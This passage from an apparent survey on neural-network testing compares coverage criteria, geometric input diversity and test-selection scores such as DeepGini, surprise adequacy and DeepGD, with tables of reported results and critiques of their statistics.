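*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* presents BayesWarp, which uses gradients to choose part of an image and confidence scores to search within it. Its use of gradients makes it a white-box tool, although it doesn't try to raise coverage. The gradients produce a saliency map, which marks the pixels with the most influence on the decision. BayesWarp groups these pixels into a region covering at most 60% of the image and changes only that region.

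For each wrong label, starting with the most likely one, BayesWarp searches for a change that lowers the network's confidence in the original label and raises its confidence in the wrong one. It divides the region into a grid of up to four by four cells, so it chooses at most 16 numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. A statistical model estimates how well each possible change will work and how uncertain that estimate is. BayesWarp samples 32 changes and picks the one with the highest sum of predicted benefit and uncertainty. Including uncertainty keeps the search from repeating the first approach that works, as the tree search does in the feature-guided method.

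The paper also reports results for BayesWarp without the saliency map. That version changes the whole image and uses only confidence scores, so it is effectively a black-box tool. The table shows the number of label changes, rounded to the nearest ten, with 10,000 alterations per starting image. Each competing coverage-guided or neuron-guided tool was run on only some of the networks.

| Network | BayesWarp | Without saliency | ADAPT | SUNTest | NSGen |
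|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 3,190 | 1,930 | 1,820 | 1,290 | – |
| LeNet-5 | 3,830 | 2,090 | 1,540 | 1,650 | – |
| VGG16 | 4,750 | 2,580 | – | 2,090 | 4,120 |
| ResNet18 | 5,260 | 3,110 | – | 1,980 | 4,090 |
| VGG19 | 5,750 | 2,690 | 3,940 | – | 4,630 |
| ResNet50 | 5,600 | 2,910 | 2,840 | – | 4,390 |

Without saliency, BayesWarp is guided only by the network's outputs. In this form, it beat two neuron-guided tools, SUNTest on all four networks where both were tested and ADAPT on three of four, but it lost to a third, NSGen, in every comparison.

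Adding the saliency map produced 66% to 114% more label changes from the same number of alterations. This comes close to directly measuring what internal information adds, though it counts failures rather than faults. It is also evidence for using gradients, not coverage. On LeNet-4, BayesWarp found far more failures than ADAPT despite a lower NC (about 60%, compared with 75%), although its top-k neuron coverage was higher.

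Part of the benefit may come simply from concentrating the changes in a smaller area. SIFT keypoints could select such an area without gradients, but the experiment did not include one chosen this way.

The results also need independent confirmation. When random changes replaced the Bayesian search, the number of label changes fell to 5.0% of the original on all six networks, matching to the last printed digit. Six separate experiments would be very unlikely to match so closely.

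## Input diversity against neuron coverage on the same test sets

Comparisons of test generators rarely isolate the effect of coverage, because each tool also alters images in its own way. Experimenters can avoid this problem by drawing many sets of unaltered images, scoring each set with several measures, and checking which scores rise with the number of errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper from 2019, reported an early result of this kind, finding no strong correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in sets of natural images. Its explanation was that natural images, unlike adversarial examples, are spread thinly across the small regions that coverage criteria define. A test set can therefore reach many new regions without including any of the few natural images that the network misclassifies.

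This left open whether another measure would do better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared seven coverage criteria with measures of input diversity, which are computed without using the tested network. They scored the same sets of natural images with both and counted estimated faults instead of failures.

### Geometric diversity

Geometric diversity (GD) measures how spread out a set of images is. It first passes each image through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and records the activations of a late layer. These numbers are the image's features, and they describe properties such as shapes and colours. GD then rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1 and puts the features in a table V, with one row per image:

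GD = det(V × Vᵀ)

V × Vᵀ is a square table that compares every image with every other. To fill in an entry, the method multiplies the two images' features one by one and adds up the products. The determinant, det, turns this table into a single number. For two images, it is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

| Features of the two images | V × Vᵀ (row by row) | GD |
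|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0 and 0, 1 | 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) | 1, 0.9 and 0.9, 0.82 | 1 × 0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.01 |

GD is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two lists of features. The first pair forms a square with an area of 1, and the second forms a thin parallelogram with an area of 0.1. With a hundred images, the area becomes a volume in a hundred dimensions. GD can then be too large for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm.

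(The examples assume features that were rescaled across a larger collection. The paper's formula rescales them within each set, which would give any two images a 0 and a 1 on every feature where they differ.)

GD is zero if two images in a set have identical features, so testers have to remove duplicates first. It is also zero if there are more images than features. VGG-16's last suitable layer provides 512 features, which is too few for a set of 1,000 images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend using the deepest layer that provides enough features.

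Like NLC, GD can fall when a tester adds an image. A set of two images with feature vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) has a GD of 1. Adding an image with vector (0, 0, 0.5) lowers it to 0.25, although the new image shares no features with the others. GD is therefore suited to comparing sets of the same size, as the experiment did.

GD is black-box because it needs nothing from the network under test, but it is still calculated from another neural network's activations. Kim and colleagues' proposed replacement for NLC was also a determinant, calculated from the tested network's own activations. GD and coverage therefore differ in both the network that supplies the activations and the formula that summarises them. Calculating GD from the tested network's activations would help to separate the effects of these two differences, but the experiment did not include this.

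### Compression distance and standard deviation

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tried normalized compression distance (NCD), which is based on the idea that similar files compress well together. For two images:

NCD = (compressed size of both together − the smaller compressed size) / the larger compressed size

If two images compress to 100 bytes each and to 110 bytes together, their NCD is 0.1. If they compress to 190 bytes together, it is 0.9. A generalized formula covers sets of more than two images.

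The simplest measure, standard deviation (STD), calculates how much each feature varies across the set and combines the results into one number. It can score a less varied set higher than a more varied one. For example, a set of four images with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 on a feature has only two kinds of image, but its standard deviation is 0.5. Four images with values spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of only 0.37.

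To check whether the measures respond to real variety, the researchers built 20 sets of 100 images, each showing only one kind of thing, such as deer. They then replaced half of the deer with trucks, and continued until each set contained ten kinds of image in equal numbers. GD rose at every step, and STD tended to rise, with small dips. NCD did not rise consistently, and its averages all lay between 0.9895 and 0.9913. The researchers dropped NCD for this reason and because it took about an hour to score one set. They suspected that the compression program and the format of the features partly caused these problems.

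The test sets in this check differed greatly in variety. Random sets of 100 digit images nearly always contain all ten digits, so a measure has to detect much smaller differences to rank them correctly.

### Estimating faults by clustering

The clustering method described earlier uses VGG-16 to extract visual features from each misclassified image, as GD does. The UMAP algorithm compresses the 512 features and two labels into fewer dimensions. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, then finds dense groups of images and sets aside those that belong to none. The researchers tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network and chose those that produced the most compact and best separated groups.

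They used four datasets and five network designs, in six pairings. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey images of clothes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found the following numbers of faults:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Misclassified test images | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 87.85% | 1,215 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 |
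| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 82.93% | 1,707 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 147 |

The retraining check worked about as well on ResNet20 as on the 12-layer network. After retraining on most of a group's images, ResNet20 correctly classified 69% of the rest, compared with 30% of the images in other groups.

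However, the check does not show that the visual features matter. All the images in a group may show the same confusion, such as 4s misclassified as 9s, and retraining on some of them would probably help with the rest even if they had nothing else in common. Ten classes allow 90 such confusions, which is close to the 85 faults found in LeNet-5 on MNIST. The other networks have more than 90 groups, so the clustering must have split at least some of their confusions into more than one group. A stricter check would compare groups that share the same confusion.

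### How often each measure rose with faults

For each of the six pairings, the researchers drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). They scored each set and counted the faults it revealed, defined as the number of groups with at least one image in the set. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between scores and faults across each batch of 60 sets, which gave 30 correlations per measure. All the sets in a batch were the same size, so differences in size could not create a correlation.

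The seven coverage criteria were NC with a threshold of 0.1, KMNC with 1,000 sections, TKNC with k set to 3, NBC, SNAC and two versions of coverage based on surprise adequacy. The likelihood-based version (LSC) estimates how probable an image's activations are given those from training, and the distance-based version (DSC) measures how far they are from the nearest training activations.

Aghababaeyan (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, the first author's doctoral thesis, lists every correlation. The table below counts those that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level and adds the range and average of all 30:

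| Measure | Significantly positive | Significantly negative | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 30 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.31 |
| STD | 10 | 0 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 0.19 |
| KMNC | 5 | 0 | −0.13 to 0.36 | 0.13 |
| TKNC | 4 | 0 | −0.16 to 0.36 | 0.13 |
| LSC | 3 | 0 | −0.10 to 0.33 | 0.11 |
| NC | 2 | 0 | −0.22 to 0.29 | 0.07 |
| NBC | 2 | 1 | −0.30 to 0.32 | 0.07 |
| SNAC | 2 | 2 | −0.29 to 0.32 | 0.06 |
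| DSC | 0 | 0 | −0.25 to 0.30 | 0.02 |

Geometric diversity (GD) correlated significantly with faults every time. Neuron coverage had a significant positive correlation with faults in only 18 of 210 comparisons, and the results varied widely. For LeNet-1, the correlation between neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and faults was −0.30 in sets of 100 images and +0.32 in sets of 200.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of faults, which is fair for practical purposes, but they go too far in also claiming that there is no correlation. If coverage had nothing to do with faults, about ten of the 210 comparisons would still be significant by chance, split evenly between positive and negative. Instead, 18 were significantly positive and 3 significantly negative. TKNC's correlation was above zero in 28 of 30 comparisons and KMNC's in 25, which suggests a real but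 weak relation. With 60 sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the experiment would usually miss one of 0.13. Detecting it reliably would take over 400 sets.

The seven criteria also leave out some candidates, including NPC. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to include sign-sign coverage and importance-driven coverage, which focuses on the neurons with the most influence on the output, but the published programs failed on their networks. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* reports a small experiment with sign-sign coverage, using 200 sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. However, this result covers only adversarial images, one network and one attack.

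### Computing time and the link to coverage

GD was generally faster to compute than coverage, even counting the time to run VGG-16. It was three to five times as fast as the two surprise criteria. KMNC, NBC and SNAC were the slowest, taking about 25 times as long as the other measures on ResNet20. NC and TKNC were faster than GD on LeNet-5, a very small network. GD takes the same time whatever network is under test, so its advantage should grow with larger networks.

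These differences in scoring time hardly matter for a single set. Scoring 400 MNIST images took between 0.4 and 49 seconds, depending on the measure, while a person might need an hour to label them. The differences matter more when a program scores thousands of candidate sets to find the best one. At 49 seconds each, 10,000 candidates would take more than five days.

The researchers also compared GD directly with coverage and concluded that the two are generally unrelated. Of the 210 comparisons in Aghababaeyan's tables (the text counts 175), only 13 were significantly positive and three significantly negative. This differs from ordinary software, where diverse tests tend to exercise more of the code.

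This conclusion also seems too strong for KMNC, which accounts for six of the 13 positive results. Its correlation with GD averaged 0.19 and reached 0.66 for one batch of SVHN images. That makes sense, because varied images should push neurons into more sections of their ranges. The printed significance levels also imply that most of these correlations came from roughly 20 to 50 sets rather than 60, which makes modest correlations even harder to detect.

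Other researchers reached a similar conclusion. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced a tool for measuring and comparing coverage criteria, found that many of them are not sensitive to how varied a test suite is or how well it detects defects.

### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A tester choosing between two random sets of the same size could pick the one with the higher GD. If scores and faults roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 means that this set would reveal more faults about 60% of the time. Choosing by KMNC, which has a correlation of 0.13, would be right about 54% of the time, and choosing at random 50%. GD is therefore a better predictor than coverage in this experiment, but it is a weak one for any particular set.

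Aghababaeyan and colleagues expected only a moderate correlation because their fault counts are approximate, and errors in the counts weaken any correlation. Random sets of equal size also differ little in GD, so there is little variation to relate to the number of faults. A set chosen to have the highest possible GD might reveal considerably more faults than a random one. The researchers did not build such sets in this experiment, but later work on input selection did, including their own tool, DeepGD.

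The number of comparisons is not a serious problem for GD. None of its 30 correlations would be significant alone under the strictest correction for 30 comparisons, but all 30 are positive, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The results are more consistent than they should be. An estimate from 60 random sets is imprecise. If the true correlation were 0.3 throughout, about a third of the estimates should have fallen below 0.25, and some should have been above 0.5. Instead, all 30 lay between 0.25 and 0.39, just above the level needed for significance. If the batches were independent, the chance that none would fall below 0.25 is about 1 in 100,000. The correlations for the coverage criteria vary as widely as expected. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the batches sharing many images, but the result needs to be repeated independently before testers rely on it.

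### Failures, faults and shared features

In preliminary experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, neither GD nor coverage correlated with the rate of misclassified images. The paper doesn't give the figures. The researchers argue that many failures have the same cause, so counting them all hides the relation with distinct faults.

This explanation works better for large sets than for small ones. A random set of 100 MNIST images contains about 12 that LeNet-5 gets wrong. If the network's 85 faults were equally common, those 12 failures would belong to about 11 different faults, so counting faults would be almost the same as counting failures. In a set of 1,000, about 120 failures would belong to just over 60 faults, and the two counts could differ much more. Yet GD's correlation with faults was almost the same for both sizes, at 0.34 and 0.35. If a few faults were very common, small sets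 would contain more repeats, so knowing how many failures belong to each fault would help to test the explanation.

Another concern is that the same VGG-16 features define both diversity and faults. Suppose a test set contains two misclassified 4s. The more their features differ, the higher GD is and the more likely the clustering is to count two faults instead of one. Some correlation between GD and faults could therefore come from the method itself, even if these feature differences have nothing to do with why the network fails.

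The researchers tested a related possibility. A diverse set contains more kinds of image, and it might reveal more faults simply because each kind brings its own group of errors. They clustered the entire test set, including correctly classified images, and counted how many of these general groups each set reached. They then compared that count with the number of faults:

| Images per set | CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | MNIST, LeNet-5 |
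|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | −0.27 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 300 | −0.04 | −0.002 |
| 400 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

None of the correlations was significantly positive, and the correlation of −0.27 was significantly negative. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took this as evidence that no hidden factor explains GD's success and that diversity may cause a test set to reveal more faults.

The check is evidence against the simple explanation that test sets with more kinds of image reveal more faults, at least for these two networks. It also shows that two counts based on VGG-16 features don't automatically rise together. But it didn't use GD, which depends on the distances between individual images as well as the number of groups. The result also makes GD's success harder to explain, because if sets with more kinds of image don't reveal more faults, it is unclear what kind of diversity GD measures.

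A more direct test would define faults without VGG-16. The researchers could cluster the failures using features from a different network, or count each confusion between two labels as one fault, as some other studies do. If GD still had a correlation of about 0.3 with these counts, shared features could not explain it. If the correlation disappeared, the original comparison would mainly show that GD agrees with a clustering method based on the same features.

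Wang, Choi and colleagues reject diversity as a goal in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*. They argue that testing should find inputs that the network misclassifies, so testers should give priority to the inputs most likely to cause errors. The preliminary result on misclassification rates partly supports them, because a tester who only wants as many failures as possible would gain nothing from GD. But a team that plans to fix a network has reason to prefer 20 failures with different causes to 200 with the same cause. A tester can also pursue both goals by first looking for images that the network will probably get wrong and then choosing a varied selection of them.

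## Choosing which inputs to label

Labelling test inputs usually takes far more effort than running the network on them. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) mention in *DeepGini* that labelling ImageNet took about nine years and more than 49,000 workers. Testers therefore label only a small share of the inputs, and try to choose those that will reveal the most failures or the largest number of distinct faults. To compare selection methods, researchers apply each one to the same inputs and allow the same number of labels.

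### Scores based on the output

DeepGini uses only the network's confidence scores:

DeepGini = 1 − (sum of the squared confidence scores)

If a two-class network gives an input confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the input's score is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. An input with confidences of 0.5 and 0.5 has a score of 0.5, so the tester labels it first. The highest possible score, which requires equal confidence in every class, is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten.

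Two even simpler scores are "vanilla softmax", which is 1 minus the highest confidence, and the margin, which is the gap between the two highest confidences. All these scores rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, DeepGini gives 0.50 for confidences of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 0.56 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), while vanilla softmax gives 0.50 and 0.40, reversing their order.

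### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) expected a network to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Their measure, surprise adequacy, has two versions, both of which compare an input's activations with those of the training data.

The likelihood-based form (LSA) estimates how common the input's activations are. It places a small bell-shaped curve around the activations of each training input and adds the curves up to get a density:

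LSA = −log(density)

A density of 0.1 gives an LSA of 2.3, and a density of 0.01 gives 4.6. For classifiers, the comparison includes only training images with the same predicted label, because an image may be typical of digits in general but unusual for a 4.

The distance-based form (DSA) works as follows:

1. Among the training images with the same predicted label, find the one whose activations are closest to the new image's. Call the distance a.
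2. From that training image, find the closest training image with a different predicted label. Call this distance b.
3. Divide a by b.

Suppose the network labels a new image as a 4. If the nearest training 4 is 2 units away, and that 4 is 5 units from the nearest training image of any other digit, DSA is 2/5, or 0.4. If the new image were 6 units from that 4 instead, DSA would be 6/5, or 1.2. DSA needs classes, so it doesn't work for a network that outputs a steering angle.

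Surprise coverage divides the score's range into sections and measures the share of them that a test suite reaches. With an upper limit of 2 and ten sections, images with DSAs of 0.4, 1.15 and 1.2 reach two sections, so coverage is 20%. Images above the limit don't count, because a very surprising image may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

A test set scores higher on surprise coverage when its inputs range from familiar to unfamiliar. That range may be sensible for a test suite, but a tester looking for failures has little reason to label familiar inputs.

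### Early comparisons

Coverage describes a whole test suite, so it needs adapting to rank single inputs. One way is to label the inputs with the highest individual coverage first. Another is to pick, at each step, the input that adds the most new coverage.

The second method soon becomes unable to rank the remaining inputs. When Feng and colleagues ranked the 10,000 MNIST test images for LeNet-5, 22 images reached the same neuron coverage (NC) as the whole set, at a threshold of 0.75. The other 9,978 added no coverage, so NC could not rank them. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) could rank many more images, but the ranking took over nine hours, compared with half a second for DeepGini.

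Experimenters compare rankings by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is higher when failures come earlier. With ten inputs and two failures, APFD is 90% if the failures come first and 10% if they come last. A random order scores about 50%. These experiments count every misclassified input as a separate fault, so APFD measures how early failures are found rather than faults.

Feng and colleagues found that DeepGini did much better than coverage, but their experiments with altered inputs used adversarial examples. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, point out that this favours output-based scores. An attack typically stops as soon as a wrong label wins, which leaves the network's confidence split between labels. They repeated the comparison with realistic corruptions, such as noise, blur and spelling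 mistakes, and trained 100 networks for each of four tasks. The table gives the average APFD for DeepGini, vanilla softmax, DSA and the best of eight coverage rankings:

| Test set | Coverage | DSA | DeepGini | Vanilla softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56.9% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| MNIST, partly corrupted | 70.4% | 69.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50.5% | 76.7% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
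| Fashion-MNIST, partly corrupted | 59.6% | 71.5% | 72.4% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 61.2% | 70.9% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, partly corrupted | 50.8% | 57.9% | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| Film reviews | 60.1% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Film reviews, partly corrupted | 54.0% | 65.2% | 68.9% | 68.9% |

DeepGini beat DSA and coverage on all eight test sets, but it was no better than ranking inputs by the network's confidence in its top prediction. DSA took over 17 minutes to rank an MNIST test set, while the output-based scores took a second or two.

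The film review results suggest that coverage can carry information about errors and still mislead a tester. Ranking the reviews by NC at a threshold of 0.75 gave an APFD of 26.5%, far below chance. Reversing the ranking, so that the reviews with the lowest coverage were labelled first, would have raised the APFD to 73.5%, as good as DeepGini's. On this network, high activations seem to have been a sign of a correct answer, and NC apparently added little information to the confidence scores.

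Surprise was more competitive for choosing retraining data, where unfamiliar inputs can be useful even if the network classifies them correctly. On partly corrupted reviews, retraining on chosen inputs raised accuracy more than retraining on random ones, by 0.48 percentage points with DSA and 0.37 with DeepGini. These differences are tiny, and across all tasks Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DSA and the simple confidence scores for retraining.

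### The 2026 comparison of 15 metrics

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 selection methods on digits, film reviews, Android apps and steering. They used 13 networks and budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, for a total of 1,640 combinations of method, budget and test setting. Some test sets were ordinary, and in others half the inputs came from one of five kinds of shift:

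- corrupted inputs, such as blurred images
- adversarial examples
- newer data, such as apps from later years
- similar data from another source
- data with different proportions of each class

The methods had three objectives: finding failures and faults, estimating the network's accuracy, and choosing data for retraining. The table shows how well nine methods found failures and faults, averaged over the four budgets, whose mean is 125 labels. Faults are groups of similar failures, as in the work on input diversity.

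| Method | What it uses | Failures, 22 classification settings | Faults, same settings | Failures, 8 steering settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 16 | 2.7 | 38 |
| DeepGini | Confidence | 59 | 6.9 | – |
| Entropy | Confidence | 59 | 7.1 | – |
| Geometric diversity (GD) | Input features | 16 | 2.7 | 38 |
| Standard deviation (STD) | Input features | 16 | 2.6 | 37 |
| NC | Activations | 9 | 2.2 | 66 |
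| KMNC | Activations | 14 | 2.2 | 52 |
| LSA | Activations | 16 | 3.3 | 45 |
| DSA | Activations and predicted labels | 105 | 10.2 | – |

DSA found almost twice as many failures as DeepGini and was among the statistically best methods in 21 of the 22 classification settings. The ranking of methods changed little with the type of shift or the number of labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend DSA for finding faults in classifiers. DSA took about ten minutes per dataset and DeepGini took less than one, but this difference is small compared with the effort of labelling.

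If this result holds up, it is strong evidence for using internal information, but it conflicts with the earlier experiments. APFD measures the whole ranking, so DSA could be excellent at choosing the first hundred inputs and mediocre after that. But in two other studies with small budgets, described below, DSA did not beat DeepGini in any of 18 comparisons and was not the best existing method in any of 92 others.

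DSA's success rate is also surprisingly high. One network classified 85% of film reviews correctly, yet it misclassified about 124 of the 125 that DSA chose. For apps from 2019, the network was right on 96% of the test set but wrong on every app that DSA chose. Accidentally using the correct labels in the DSA calculation could produce such figures, so other researchers should check the code and repeat the experiment before testers rely on its results.

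The fault counts have clearer problems. One method averages −0.75 faults in one steering setting, and several methods have more faults than failures in one setting with Android apps. Two different sets of film reviews have identical fault counts for all 15 methods. Small differences in fault counts therefore mean little, though the gap between confidence scores and coverage is large.

Even with these problems, the results are discouraging for diversity on its own. Test sets chosen for high GD revealed no more faults than random sets, probably because the network got most of their varied inputs right. The correlation between GD and faults in random test sets had suggested that they might reveal many more.

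Coverage did best on steering. NC found 66 failures, compared with 38 for random selection, and was among the best methods in six of eight settings. Confidence scores were unavailable because a steering network outputs only an angle. Zhang and colleagues averaged the number of failures over 11 error limits from 0 to 25 degrees. At a limit of 0, almost every prediction counts as a failure, which adds about 11 to every method's average and makes NC's relative advantage look smaller than it is. They did not test a simple output-based method, such as choosing images with large predicted steering angles. NC may have picked out sharp turns, which a tester could also find that way.

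Methods that find many failures are bad at estimating accuracy, because the inputs they choose are not typical. In classification, random selection had the smallest average error, at 1.97 percentage points, followed closely by STD and GD, while DSA's error was 73 points.

For retraining classifiers, KMNC gave the largest average gain in accuracy, 4.37 percentage points, followed by GD with 4.31. Retraining on inputs selected by DSA lowered accuracy by 0.28 points. Across all 30 settings, the gain was 4.29 points with KMNC and 4.04 with random selection, a small advantage for a method that took about an hour per dataset.

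### Combining confidence with diversity

A tester who labels the inputs with the highest DeepGini scores may get many versions of the same failure. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGD*, tried to avoid this by looking for sets of images with both a high average DeepGini score and high GD. Their method, also called DeepGD, is a genetic algorithm:

1. It starts with 700 random sets of the required size.
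2. It combines pairs of sets, joining the images with the highest DeepGini scores from each.
3. In many of the new sets, it takes the 2% of images with the lowest DeepGini scores and replaces the half of them that add least to diversity.
4. It keeps the sets that do best on the two goals and repeats the process for 300 rounds.
5. From the final sets, it chooses the one that comes closest to the best values reached for both goals.

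The researchers used the networks and estimated faults from their earlier study of diversity. The table shows the faults found with 100 labels, as a percentage of the most that 100 images could reveal. For NC, it gives the better result from two thresholds, and for surprise, the better result from LSA and DSA.

| Data and network | Random | NC | Surprise | DeepGini | Vanilla softmax | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
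| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 14 | 21 | 35 | 54 | 55 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 11 | 10 | 42 | 56 | 52 | 57 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 12 | 25 | 31 | 28 | 41 | 42 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 13 | 16 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 10 | 18 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 11 | 9 | 19 | 43 | 43 | 47 |

DeepGD was best or tied for best on every network, but most of its success came from the confidence scores. On average, it found about three more faults per 100 labels than vanilla softmax. With 500 labels, its average lead fell to about two percentage points.

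As in the earlier study, the same VGG-16 features define both diversity and faults, which may inflate this lead. A retraining experiment avoids this problem. Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained each network on 300 chosen images and tested it on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies of the test images. Retraining on DeepGD's choices produced 38% of the improvement that came from retraining on all the altered images, compared with 30% to 32% for the three other black-box methods. So adding diversity seems useful, at least for repairing a network.

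### Confidently wrong inputs

Output-based scores fail when a network is wrong but confident. If it labels a closed 4 as a 9 with a confidence of 0.99, the DeepGini score is at most about 0.02, and the image goes near the end of the labeling queue. If the network mislabels all closed 4s this confidently, a tester may never find the fault.

DeepGini's APFD of 98% on MNIST means that the digit classifiers were rarely confident when they were wrong. DeepGini scored only 71% on CIFAR-10, which left much more room for activations to help, but DSA scored 61%. On corrupted inputs, DSA nearly caught up with DeepGini on Fashion-MNIST but fell much further behind on MNIST.

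A classifier loses some information just before its output. Its last layer produces numbers called logits, which the softmax function converts into confidences that add up to 1. Only the differences between logits affect the confidences, so logits of (1, 0) and (11, 10) both become 0.73 and 0.27.

*MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) uses logits to test fine-tuned networks, which developers have trained on general data and then adapted to a new setting with a smaller dataset. It trains a small network to predict whether the fine-tuned network will misclassify an input. The idea is that errors are more likely where fine-tuning has changed the network's decision, so the small network receives the logits of the original and fine-tuned networks, the differences between those logits, whether the two predicted labels agree, and two scores of how familiar the input is to each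 network. It learns from labelled examples, including some that the fine-tuned network misclassified with high confidence.

The researchers compared MetaSel with ten other methods on corrupted images, labeling 1% to 10% of the test set. They scored each method by the number of failures it found, as a share of the most it could have found with that many labels. On moderately corrupted images, MetaSel closed an average of 28% to 33% of the gap between the best other method and a perfect score. For example, if the best other method found 80 failures with 100 labels, MetaSel would close 30% of the gap by finding 86.

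MetaSel's success does not show how much internal information contributed, because MetaSel also has the original network and labelled mistakes to learn from. The results for the other methods are more informative. This table counts how often each was the best apart from MetaSel:

| Method | What it uses | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-model | Confidence, and disagreement with separately trained copies | 43 of 92 |
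| DATIS | Activations and the correct labels of similar training images | 27 |
| Nearest-neighbour smoothing | Confidence averaged with that on similar test images | 15 |
| DeepGini, vanilla softmax or margin | Confidence | 6 |
| TestRank | Logits and similar inputs | 1 |
| LSA, DSA or a third surprise score | Activations | 0 |

DATIS can flag confident mistakes because it ignores the network's confidence. It finds the training images whose activations are most similar to the new image's and gives closer ones more weight. It then divides the total weight of the images with the strongest competing label by the total weight of those with the network's label. If the network labels an image 9 with a confidence of 0.99, but the similar training images labelled 4 have a total weight of 0.8 and those labelled 9 have 0.2, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the image goes near the front of the queue for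 labelling.

Its results suggest that activations can help find errors when the network's confidence does not, provided the method also uses the training images' correct labels. But Meta-model, which compares the outputs of several networks, did better more often. It can also catch a confident mistake if the other copies give different answers, although the developers must train those copies first. A more direct test would use only inputs on which the network's confidence is above 0.99 and compare how many errors each method finds.

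## Whether the two kinds of information add up

Two testing methods complement each other if using both reveals more faults than spending the same budget on the better one alone. Two methods can each find faults the other misses and still not meet this standard, because almost any method finds more faults when it runs for longer.

### A hypothetical test at equal cost

Suppose a tester can spend 100 hours on each of two methods. All the numbers in this example are invented:

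| Plan | Hours | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box method | 100 | 40 |
| White-box method | 100 | 35 |
| Both methods, with 30 faults in common | 200 | 45 |
| Black-box method alone | 200 | 46 |

The white-box method added no detection power, even though it found five faults that the black-box method missed in its first 100 hours. Those five bring the total to 45, but another 100 hours of black-box testing would have found six more, for a total of 46. The added detection power is therefore 45 − 46 = −1.

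The answer would be different if the black-box method had stalled at 42 faults, because the white-box method would then have added three. The black-box method could stall if it picks inputs on which the network has low confidence and the remaining faults are wrong outputs given with high confidence. The result depends on how quickly the black-box method is still finding faults when the tester considers switching.

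The overlap between the faults two methods find can't show on its own whether the two kinds of information add up. Most methods involve some chance, so two runs of the same method also find different faults. If two 100-hour runs of the black-box method found 40 faults each and shared 34, they would find 46 together. An overlap of 30 between different methods is hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs of one method overlap.

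Few experiments on coverage make this comparison. BayesWarp's results with and without its saliency map are close to it, but they concern gradients. The closest experiment on coverage is in a paper that also introduced a black-box form of coverage.

### Coverage of a learned input space

Testers of ordinary software often list the properties of an input that matter, such as a customer's age and country, and check which combinations they have tried. Images don't come with such a list, so two research groups used the numbers in an image's latent code instead. They trained a variational autoencoder, which pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution around zero and so makes them easier to divide into sections.

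Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, divide each of the d numbers in the code into k sections, each containing an equal share of the training images. They define manifold combination coverage (MCC) as:

MCC = (combinations of sections that at least one input reaches) / k^d

Suppose the code for a digit has two numbers, which happen to describe the thickness and tilt of the strokes, and the range of each number is divided into three sections. A suite with a thin digit leaning left, a thin upright digit and two thick digits leaning right covers three of the nine combinations, so its MCC is 33%.

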